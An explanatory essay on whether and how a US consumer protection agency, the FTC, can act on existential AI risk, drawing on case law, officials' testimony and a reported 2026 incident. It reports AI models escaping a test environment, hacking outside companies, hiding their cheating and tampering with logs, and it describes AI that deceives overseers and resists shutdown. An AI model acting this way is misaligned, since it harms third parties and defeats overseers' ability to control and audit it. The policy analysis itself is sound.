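# Should Regulators Take Existential AI Risk Seriously? What a Consumer Protection Agency Can and Cannot Do

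## What existential AI risk is, and what a regulator's mandate is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Opinion varies widely on how likely this is, even among the people who build the systems, and on which public bodies should deal with it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from deceptive or harmful business conduct and polices competition between firms. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and a safety watchdog over the technology's potential dangers (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

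### Existential and catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive. Legislators set their own thresholds for the term, so an event can count as a catastrophe under one statute but not another. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their own future. After a catastrophe, people can compensate survivors, collect evidence and fix the rules, which is how most regulation has improved, but after extinction nobody would be left to do this.

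People who fear such outcomes describe three main routes to them. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it or switch it off. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. In the article's worst case, this begins when AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain it.

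Misuse starts with a person or group that intends harm. AI could make it much easier to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple critical infrastructure. Most such attacks would be catastrophic but not existential, though a sufficiently deadly engineered pathogen might be existential.

AI could concentrate power dangerously even if it obeyed its operators and no terrorist used it. A small group in a company or government might use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so take power that nobody could later remove. If that arrangement lasted, humanity would survive but lose its prospects. The FTC also worries about concentration, but of market share rather than control of a state.

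Estimates of these risks often refer to different outcomes. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. All of these are personal judgments, and Axios observed that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

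### What a mandate is

A regulator's mandate is the purposes and powers that a statute gives it, and the regulator must act within them. In the United States, Congress writes the statute and decides whether the agency can demand documents, make rules, sue, or hold a product back from sale. Congress also funds the agency and can attach conditions to the money. The President nominates the agency's leaders and the Senate confirms them. Companies that think the agency has gone too far can challenge it in court.

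Congress can narrow an agency's mandate by restricting its spending, even when the statute remains in force. In 1991 Congress gave the FTC several duties under a law on bank deposit insurance. The agency lacked the resources and expertise to perform them effectively, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and since 1992 Congress has forbidden it to spend money on some or all of them. Proposals to give a consumer agency oversight of advanced AI should take that precedent into account.

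An agency that steps outside its mandate can lose in court even when it is right about the danger. This happened to the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931). Raladam sold an "obesity cure" called Marmola, which contained dried thyroid, and advertised it as safe and scientific. The FTC found that people could not generally take the product safely without medical advice, and it ordered the company to stop making the claims. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence supported the finding of danger, but it ruled against the FTC because the statute then covered only "unfair methods of competition" and the agency had not shown that the advertisements hurt any competitor. Justice Sutherland wrote for the Court that broader powers, if desirable, "must be conferred by Congress".

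After its defeat, FTC staff sued Raladam again in 1935, this time with detailed proof that the company's claims would divert trade from active rivals, and the agency won in 1942. Meanwhile, as the FTC recounts, Congress had passed the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938, which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the statute, so the agency no longer had to prove harm to competitors. The same two options remain open for AI. An agency can build a case that fits existing law, or Congress can change the law. But the gravity of a harm does not by itself bring it within an agency's powers, and Raladam suggests that this would be true even of extinction.

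The President can now remove FTC commissioners at will. For about ninety years, the President could remove a commissioner only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that within days the agency released an AI policy statement that closely tracks the administration's wider AI agenda.

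The decision affects who sets the FTC's priorities but doesn't change the agency's statutory powers. A President could press the commissioners to put AI safety first or to drop it, depending on how seriously the President takes the risk of extinction, but could not grant a power that Congress has withheld. Congress can still take powers back, split up the agency, or require a quorum or a supermajority before the commissioners act, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

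### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition, as part of the campaign to "bust the trusts", or large industrial combinations. A 1938 amendment added consumer protection, and in 1975 Congress let the agency adopt trade rules for whole industries. The FTC describes itself as the only federal agency with both consumer protection and competition jurisdiction across broad sectors of the economy. It has duties under more than 80 laws, including those on telemarketing, credit reporting, children's online privacy and mergers. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices, matters most for AI.

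The FTC is small for the territory it covers. Congress gave it $383.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the agency asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 full-time positions, 583 of them for consumer protection. Five commissioners are supposed to lead it, with no more than three from one party. President Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025, and in December 2026 the Senate was considering Chris Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection work and would be the third Republican (Godoy, 2026, *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*).

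The FTC is mainly a law enforcement agency. If its staff suspect that a company has misled customers about a product's safety, they open an investigation, normally without announcing it. They can send the company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order much like a subpoena, for documents, testimony and written answers. If the company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. To take the next step, the commissioners need "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law or has broken it (FTC, 2025). They may then issue a complaint, which an administrative law judge hears in a trial-like proceeding, or go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

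Many companies prefer to settle. A company that settles a case in the FTC's own tribunal signs a consent agreement, usually without admitting liability, and gives up its right to judicial review. The public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A final order can govern a company's conduct long after the original dispute, and a company that violates it faces civil penalties. If a bad practice is prevalent, the FTC can write a rule against it. The procedure is burdensome, with informal hearings and limited rights of cross-examination, but anyone who knowingly breaks the rule also faces civil penalties.

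An AI developer does not need the FTC's permission to release a model, whereas a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. If the FTC objects to a model, it must find a breach of the law and prove it. The guide does describe one system of advance review, for large mergers, in which the parties must notify the government and wait before they close the deal. The FTC can also ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, which allows it to act before any harm occurs. But it must still identify an impending violation, and a product's danger alone may not count as one.

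Governments set up safety bodies to test or oversee advanced AI for severe risks. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff ask what a model can do, such as how long it can sustain a complex cyberattack without human help, whereas FTC lawyers ask whether a company has broken the law. A developer could therefore comply with Section 5 even if its model failed all the institute's tests, or violate it by deceiving customers about a model that posed no severe risk.

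### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability in an environment it had meant to be isolated, but according to OpenAI (2026), they got out, reached the internet and took the test answers from Hugging Face's database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and an account at another service, as well as OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI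 staff had received an alert about suspicious activity on June 27 but let the evaluation continue. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. By late August, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

The breach is real but limited evidence about loss of control. The models left their test environment and attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to, which is the kind of behaviour that the warnings describe. But OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI attributes what followed to the pursuit of a narrow testing goal, and security staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. The breach came nowhere near a catastrophe as defined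 above. Before July, an official who asked what an uncontrolled AI system would look like was given a thought experiment. The breach matters to regulators because it gave them a real case to examine, with a named company, an injured party, a date on which staff had seen a warning, and records to demand.

### Three meanings of "taking the risk seriously"

An agency can take existential risk seriously by believing the risk is real, monitoring it, or using its legal powers because of it. People who argue about the FTC often treat these as the same thing, and much of their disagreement disappears once they distinguish them.

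Belief, meaning officials' judgment that the danger is likely enough to matter, has no legal effect of its own. A commissioner might agree with Hubinger's 10% estimate and still have no statute to apply, much as the commissioners of 1931 were right about Marmola but lost in court.

Monitoring requires less legal justification than enforcement. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices, including for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC may publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest, and may share confidential information with other enforcement agencies. Officials could do all this while quite unsure whether extinction is a serious prospect, and their uncertainty would be a good reason to do it.

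Using legal powers because of the risk is the most demanding of the three, since a complaint or an order has to satisfy a court. But the motive for a case can differ from its legal ground. The FTC could sue an AI developer for lying about its safety testing, just as it would sue a seller of diet pills for false claims. The commissioners who voted for the suit might be worried about human extinction or only about false advertising, but the court would look at the claim and the consumers it misled. An agency therefore has more room to act than its critics sometimes allow, though fear of extinction would not strengthen a weak case.

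People hold four views on what a consumer protection agency should do about existential AI risk. Some say the risk lies outside the agency's job, and that it should keep to the harms Congress told it to police. Others say existing law already covers dangerous AI and regulators should enforce it now. A more sceptical group argues that talk of extinction distracts regulators from present harms or serves the AI industry's interests. A fourth group wants specialist safety bodies to take the lead, because they have the technical staff and the purpose that a consumer agency lacks.

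## The view that existential risk is outside a consumer regulator's job

People who hold this view think that a consumer protection agency should spend its time protecting consumers, and that Congress should decide who deals with anything larger. They can hold it and still believe that AI could cause human extinction. Democrats and Republicans at the FTC have both taken versions of this position, although they agree on little else about AI.

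### The January 2025 staff post

On January 3, 2025, seventeen days before Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as chair, FTC staff published "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" on the agency's technology blog. They noted that "AI safety" means different things to different people, declined to define it, and set existential risk aside in two sentences, describing it as a danger from "some sort of AI agent or cyborg of the future".

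Staff took up commercial surveillance, fraud, impersonation and illegal discrimination instead. They reasoned that consumers already encounter AI, often without knowing it, in tools that help decide who gets medical care, a home, a job or a loan. No statute exempts AI, so companies that deploy these tools must obey existing law.

Each of the listed cases involved a product in use, people it affected, and a claim or failure that lawyers could document. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly tagged shoppers as thieves, particularly women and people of colour. The FTC alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it or to track false matches afterwards. Other companies made allegedly baseless claims that a phone app could detect melanoma, or misled customers about deleting voice recordings.

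Staff called extinction "speculation" but did not argue that it was unlikely. They relied mainly on the agency's mission, and their phrase "immediate concerns" left them room to return to the subject if the evidence changed.

The FTC took the post down in August 2025, according to Gizmodo, which cited Wired. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* noted that the agency gave no explanation. The removal is poor evidence that the new leadership had changed its mind about extinction, because the agency also took down other AI posts from Khan's time, including one on consumers' worries and one on open models, and Ferguson later argued for narrow limits of his own.

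### Bedoya's doubts

Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic commissioner, was more direct about the risk itself, telling an audience of privacy professionals in *Early Thoughts on Generative AI* (2023) that "I do not see the existential threats to our society that others do". But he thought generative AI differed from any consumer product his colleagues had dealt with, because its makers often could not predict or explain what it did.

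Bedoya gave the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its engineers had removed non-English websites from the training data, yet the model could translate between English and French. About 10 megabytes of French had slipped past the filter, one five-hundredth of what comparable earlier systems had used, and GPT-2 still beat some of them. Experts also disagreed about how language models played chess, and OpenAI's chief executive was telling interviewers that he was a little bit scared of the technology. Bedoya asked his listeners to imagine a company launching the iPhone to 100 million people without knowing what it could do or why, while saying it was frightened of it. He said consumer protection authorities had "never reckoned with" anything like this.

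He worried that talk of existential threats would draw attention away from automated decisions about parole, hiring, housing, loans and hospital care. Researchers have since tested this claim in experiments. He also thought companies were using the threat as a reason to disclose less. OpenAI had cited both safety and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware and training.

Bedoya said he spoke for himself, not for the Commission. An official's estimate of the risk can differ from the agency's stance, and it doesn't determine what policies the official will support. Bedoya doubted the existential threat but still wanted government and outside researchers to stress-test the models, which many people who fear extinction also want.

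### Ferguson's testimony

Ferguson, a Republican, set out the current leadership's position before the Senate Commerce Committee on April 15, 2026. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him how the FTC would protect consumers from AI's harmful effects without holding back innovation. Ferguson answered that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". He said the agency's laws did not allow that role, that the role would not fit the President's priorities, and that Congress had to set the rules.

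In the meantime, Ferguson said, the FTC would not act against "AI qua AI", meaning the technology itself. It would pursue people who use AI for fraud, and companies in the "application layer", which sell products built on AI models, if they misrepresent what those products do. He was objecting to broad early regulation like the European Union's AI Act, which he called "a recipe for killing innovation", and did not mention extinction in this exchange. But a general duty on frontier developers to prevent catastrophe would be hard to reconcile with his remarks.

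The President's priorities could change much more easily than the statute. Five months after the hearing, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reported the agency's investigation, and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reported subpoenas in October. Ferguson could still call this consistent with his testimony, because officials are asking whether the companies broke the FTC Act through unfair or deceptive conduct, according to the summary of CBS and ABC reporting in *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

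### Authority from Congress

Elected legislators should decide which dangers the state polices and what the public gives up for that protection. Regulating frontier AI to prevent extinction could mean slowing a valuable technology, perhaps while rival countries pressed ahead. FTC commissioners have no electoral mandate to make that trade-off. They stated the general principle to the Senate in the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026): "We don't get to pick and choose what laws we like".

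Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the April hearing and once ran the FTC's policy planning office, said the agency wrote so many rules in the 1960s and 1970s that even the Washington Post called it the "national nanny", and Congress refused to fund it until it reformed. He also blamed Congress for treating the FTC as a "regulatory genie" to be summoned whenever a new technology causes trouble. Recent Supreme Court decisions give legal support to his complaint. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

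Yet Congress wrote Section 5 broadly on purpose. Cruz himself told the committee that legislators had left its key terms undefined so that the FTC could develop them case by case, with the courts as a check. Ferguson sometimes relies on that breadth. Although he described Section 5 as a 1930s statute "not aimed at the modern data economy" and regretted that Congress had passed no national privacy law, he also pointed with approval to the FTC's settlement with General Motors, which had allegedly collected data from drivers without their knowledge or consent. If the agency can police data practices that Congress never specifically addressed, the lack of an AI statute can't by itself stop it from policing AI developers.

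The FTC's limited legal authority is a good reason for it not to license frontier models or decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable. This objection has little bearing on ordinary deception cases over false safety claims, because Congress has already authorised the agency to bring them.

### Competence

Cruz also asked Ferguson whether the FTC should oversee college sports. Ferguson said the agency was "really good" at competition, fraud and unfairness, which it had handled for a century, but became less skilled the further Congress took it from that work. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI that might escape human control.

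The FTC's size and mix of staff support his view. It has asked for fewer than 1,200 positions to cover most of the economy. Ferguson said it has a little over 75 economists with doctorates. When he praised his staff to the senators, he listed litigators, investigators, economists, statisticians and paralegals, but no engineers or AI researchers. The FTC likewise credits its work to two enforcement bureaus, a policy office and an economics bureau. It has employed technologists, some of whom wrote one of the deleted posts, but it is not set up to test frontier models.

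An agency can do harm by judging what it does not understand. FTC staff might have to decide whether a model was hiding its abilities from testers, or whether its safeguards would stop a determined person from designing a pathogen. If they were too strict, they could block a useful product, and if they were too lenient, the public might take their approval as proof of safety.

But Ferguson's own examples suggest that the agency can learn. He mentioned a federal law on doping and safety in horse racing, which Congress placed under the FTC even though it was far from the agency's usual work. "We've gotten good at it," he said. For the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law that requires online platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request, the agency built a new complaints site and looked for staff with suitable skills. In both cases, the agency built its expertise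 after Congress assigned the task. Frontier AI would be much harder to learn, and the FTC would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand it, so Congress might reasonably prefer to build that expertise elsewhere.

The agency also needs less technical skill to catch a lie than to certify a model. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) describes a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, but its internal tests found 53.2% on non-academic writing, little better than chance. FTC lawyers could make that case by comparing an advertisement with the company's records. They could do the same if a frontier developer misdescribed its safety tests, although they would need outside help to judge whether the tests were any good.

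### Evidence of harm

Officials who take this view also want proof of injury before they act. Mufarrige supports rules that are narrow, rest on strong empirical evidence and solve a clearly defined market failure. He objects to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". This was one of his reasons for welcoming the FTC's decision to drop an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. A regulator who acts on a guess imposes definite costs for benefits that may never appear. Ferguson told the senators that the agency's economists had a preliminary estimate of the cost of a proposed Biden-era rule on AI and algorithmic pricing, and he called the figure "staggering". Cruz cited reports that put the cost at more than $65 billion over ten years.

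That figure is weak support, since Ferguson declined to disclose the analysis behind it and neither man compared the rule's expected benefits with its costs. The general worry is more serious, because nobody can estimate the risk by counting past extinctions, and an agency that accepted every frightening scenario as evidence could justify almost any intervention.

The FTC does not always wait for injury, even in ordinary cases, and an agency that did could never act against extinction in time. Bedoya said that the FTC had frequently sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable risks, and that it had little patience with companies that excused themselves by calling a product a "black box". The Rite Aid complaint partly concerned tests the company should have run before using the system on customers. A better standard than proven harm is therefore whether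 a competent company should have foreseen the danger. A court would still have to decide whether such a remote catastrophe counts as "likely" injury under Section 5.

Under that standard, the answer can change. In January 2025, FTC staff could reasonably treat an AI agent that defied its makers as a future problem. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 made losses of control on a smaller scale foreseeable, though it did not show that such an agent could end humanity. The evidential case for staying out is now weaker than when staff wrote their post, although the agency's statutory powers are the same.

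### The cost to other cases

An FTC lawyer who spends two years on a frontier developer can't spend that time on other investigations. The agency received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 1.1 million of them about robocalls. It has brought 175 cases over such calls against 575 companies and 449 individuals, and complaints have fallen by more than 52% since 2021. The FTC credits its enforcement with much of that decline. In one debt relief case aimed mainly at older Americans, the individual defendants agreed to surrender assets worth about $12.8 million. There is no comparable record for preventing extinction, so the agency would give up fairly predictable benefits for something it could not measure.

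Someone worried about extinction will respond by pointing to the size of the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an FTC case reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The United States has about 340 million people, so the case would save 340 American lives on average, which would justify setting aside a good many robocall cases. But nobody has shown that an FTC lawsuit would reduce the risk by that much, or at all. The cost argument is most convincing when it rests on the agency's limited influence over the danger. If it rests only on the danger being remote, it can fail, because a very small probability of a very large loss can still be a large expected loss.

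The trade-off is also only partial, because a single case about false safety claims could both protect today's customers and expose a dangerous practice. Complaints do not dictate the agency's priorities either. Senator Ed Markey noted at the hearing that the FTC's report on more than six million complaints from 2024 never mentioned gender-affirming care, a subject the agency had chosen to pursue. Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Mark Meador replied that thousands of people had complained once the agency asked. Whatever the merits of that choice, it shows that commissioners can look for problems on their own initiative.

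### Monitoring, and the gap that remains

Even if the FTC lacks the authority to regulate existential risk, it can gather information about it. Ferguson has already accepted this approach for companion chatbots. Under Section 6(b), the agency has ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they evaluate and monitor the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Ferguson told the senators that he would rather study a new technology and then enforce the law prudently than rush "headlong" into major cases. With a similar order, the agency could ask frontier developers what dangerous abilities they test for, what warnings their staff have received, and who can stop a test. The companies would have to supply much of the expertise the agency lacks.

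Monitoring also has drawbacks and limits. At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked when the FTC would finish its study of surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. Ferguson could not give a date, although staff had released their research summaries a year earlier. A study of frontier AI at this pace might describe models that the companies had already replaced. It could also delay the creation of a body with real powers if the public assumed that the FTC was handling the danger because it was collecting documents.

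The main weakness in saying "not our job" is that it relies on some other body having the job. The answer may be right for the FTC, but if every other agency can truthfully give it too, nobody is responsible. Ferguson left the matter to Congress. When he and Blackburn discussed Congress's plans, she summarised her draft AI bill as protecting children, creators and communities and guarding against censorship, and he adopted the same list. Neither mentioned catastrophic risk in that exchange, so Congress could pass a law along those lines without making anyone responsible for preventing extinction.

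A gap in the law gives the FTC no extra power, as the Raladam case showed, but it does give officials a reason to tell Congress exactly what falls outside their authority. Senator Andy Kim asked Meador where the agency's authority fell short in protecting children online. Meador said it was difficult to state all the gaps, and the chatbot study would help the FTC find them and report back.

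## The view that existing law already covers dangerous AI and should be enforced

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, thinks officials can act on dangerous AI without waiting for Congress. In her view, the law already forbids companies to release dangerous products, AI has no exemption, and prosecutors and regulators should enforce the law. An official who agrees with her doesn't need to decide how likely extinction is, because a case would depend on what the company did. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, now accepts much of this, although the two disagree about what Congress should do next.

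### Khan's argument

Khan set out her position on X on September 13, 2026, while politicians and researchers were debating new legal regimes for AI. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes her as saying that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". In April 2023, when she and other regulators promised to crack down on harmful uses of AI, she had already told companies that there was no AI exemption (Fortune, 2023). By October 2026 she was applying the same principle to AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

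Khan's reasons are partly historical. In a July conversation published as *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), she said firms often use a new technology to argue that old laws are out of date. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she recalled that social media companies did this a decade ago and offered to police themselves, and she called the result a "proven failure".

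Khan's post slightly overstates the law. No general US statute requires a developer to test a model before releasing it, so releasing an untested model isn't in itself illegal. The developer gets into legal trouble when the model injures someone who can sue, or when the company has misled people about its testing. Khan's claim about chief executives is better supported, at least in civil cases, because the FTC regularly sues individuals as well as companies.

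She was more careful on October 4, when George Stephanopoulos of ABC asked whether AI leaders could be responsible for models that went rogue without their intending it. Khan replied that private lawsuits were already raising that issue. She said that if agents kept behaving dangerously and companies kept building them the same way, that would raise "very serious questions". She also cited reporting that the companies were "very much on notice" of what their systems might do. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the June 27 alert supports that claim. By early October the company had also disclosed that its agents had hacked two Australian government agencies.

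### The penny candy case

AI executives often say that they can't slow down because their rivals would overtake them. Khan thinks a developer may be breaking the ban on unfair methods of competition if it does something dangerous knowing that rivals may have to follow. She relies on *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision.

Keppel made penny candy for children and hid a one-cent coin in a few of the pieces in each box, so that a lucky child got the price back. Some competitors thought it wrong to teach children to gamble and lost sales because they refused to copy the scheme. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, an appeals court set the order aside, and the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. Keppel had not lied to anyone or tried to build a monopoly, but it had left its competitors to choose between losing business and adopting "a practice which they are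 under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". The FTC could point to injured competitors, which it had failed to do when it lost the Raladam case three years earlier.

Suppose an AI developer cut short its containment work to release a model two months early, and a more careful rival lost customers while it finished testing. That rival would be in the position of the candy makers who refused to run a lottery. The FTC would not have to prove that the model released early was likely to kill anyone.

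To rely on Keppel, however, the FTC would have to find a company that wants to be more careful than its rivals. If all the leading developers take similar risks willingly, none of them is acting against its conscience, and Keppel doesn't fit. Courts have also become warier of this part of Section 5. In 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of petrol additives, partly because the agency had no clear standard for when conduct that broke no antitrust law was unfair. Keppel might support a case against one developer that drops a precaution its rivals have kept, but it would be much harder to use against all the developers in the race.

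### Ferguson on people and tools

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson, at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, objected to people describing AI agents as though they were human, because this could shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

This position is compatible with Ferguson's opposition to the FTC's order against Rytr in 2024. He argued then that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because customers could use its writing tool to produce fake reviews. In both cases he would hold responsible whoever directed the tool, which would have been the customers in Rytr's case and was OpenAI in July, when it gave its own models their instructions.

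His analogy is less helpful when an AI system does something nobody asked for, which is the case that people worried about loss of control care about most. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. A closer comparison might be a dog that escapes from a badly fenced yard and bites a neighbour. The owner didn't order the bite but may still have to pay for it. A negligence claim can work this way, because the court asks whether the owner took reasonable care.

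Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task and what limits they set. Such logs could be difficult to secure. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators that the agents in the July test spent days trying to hide their cheating and also tried to interfere with logs. Investigators could not simply trust logs that a system had tried to alter.

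### Hacking laws and intent

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the same Senate hearing on September 30. He invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the July incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession. But the agents were not employees, and liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, depends on a person's state of mind.

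Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. They must also be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that no human at a frontier developer directed or even suggested the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute to bring a charge.

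Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed. He argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it hadn't known its agents might do this, and that after the third or fourth incident no company could. His argument has some force, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular test will break into a particular company's servers. Lawyers would more naturally call running a test with only the general knowledge reckless than intentional. Repeated incidents would help a negligence claim more, because the plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable.

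Ohm thought victims might have other remedies under existing law, including state negligence and product liability claims and the federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent under Section 5, which gives it an advantage over a criminal prosecutor. Still, Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and wanted Congress to act. He urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays damages whether or not it was careless.

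His testimony supports Khan's claim that AI has no exemption from existing law, but it also shows that the law covers AI unevenly. A human hacker who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face criminal charges, while OpenAI probably faces civil claims at most, under doctrines that courts have barely begun to apply to autonomous software.

### New statutes and trust in the FTC

Ferguson does not want new AI laws yet. He told the Reuters audience that Congress might consider them once officials had concluded that product liability and consumer protection law were not enough, and that even then it should not listen only to the established AI companies. Waiting for that conclusion makes sense for most products, but with a risk of extinction, the proof that existing law was insufficient might be the catastrophe itself. A smaller failure, such as a court dismissing a strong claim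 because no human had intended the harm, could provide that proof in time, but Congress would have to notice and respond quickly.

Khan wants officials to enforce current law while Congress writes new law. "Congress needs to legislate," she told ABC, and she compared AI with railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Drug makers and reactor operators need approval in advance, so her comparison suggests lawsuits after the fact are not enough for the most dangerous technologies, even if she thinks prosecutors should start with them.

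Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a similar argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She favours additional safety laws but objects to giving up existing laws in exchange. She says AI companies have cited catastrophic risk to seek their own regulator, a bar on state enforcement and immunity from antitrust law. She thinks a company's warnings of disaster give the public a reason to strengthen liability.

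Members of Congress disagree on this question within parties as well as between them. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, is preparing a bill to make developers liable for attacks by their agents, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. In early December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) described House Democrats calling for new guardrails while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

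Khan doesn't trust the present FTC to enforce them either. She told viewers to take its investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because by her account Ferguson had said that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. This is a reasonable concern whoever is president, since the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to remove commissioners at will. Trump had also just hosted AI executives who signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which he described as "morally" binding. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC could enforce such commitments, since a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then leaves it out may be deceiving people, but the commissioners would have to be willing to bring the case.

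Teachout's answer is to have many enforcers. If state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, a company that wins over the federal agency could still face lawsuits from them. *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are already applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents.

### From small failures to catastrophe

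People who favour enforcement think that offences such as break-ins and false safety claims are connected to the risk of extinction. Without that connection, enforcing the law against them would do little to prevent extinction. A developer that lost control of a very powerful system would probably have made recognisable mistakes beforehand. Its containment might have failed, its testers might have missed a dangerous ability, or its managers might have assured the public that untested safeguards worked.

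Companies already make mistakes in containing and testing weaker models, and the harm is small enough for people to survive and investigate. An enforcer then has a victim, documents and possibly a breach of the law. A court order can force the developer to fix its containment or testing, and other developers may fix theirs to avoid a similar order. By the time someone builds a model capable of catastrophe, the industry would have better safety practices.

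Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" in his Senate testimony. The July breach fits that description because weak containment and a neglected alert let the agents reach a company's servers, and the same failures with a more capable model could have been far worse.

The argument works best for loss of control, and for misuse where a company has neglected its safeguards. It does little to address a small group using obedient AI to seize power, because the containment might hold, the tests might be accurate, and the customers might get exactly what they paid for.

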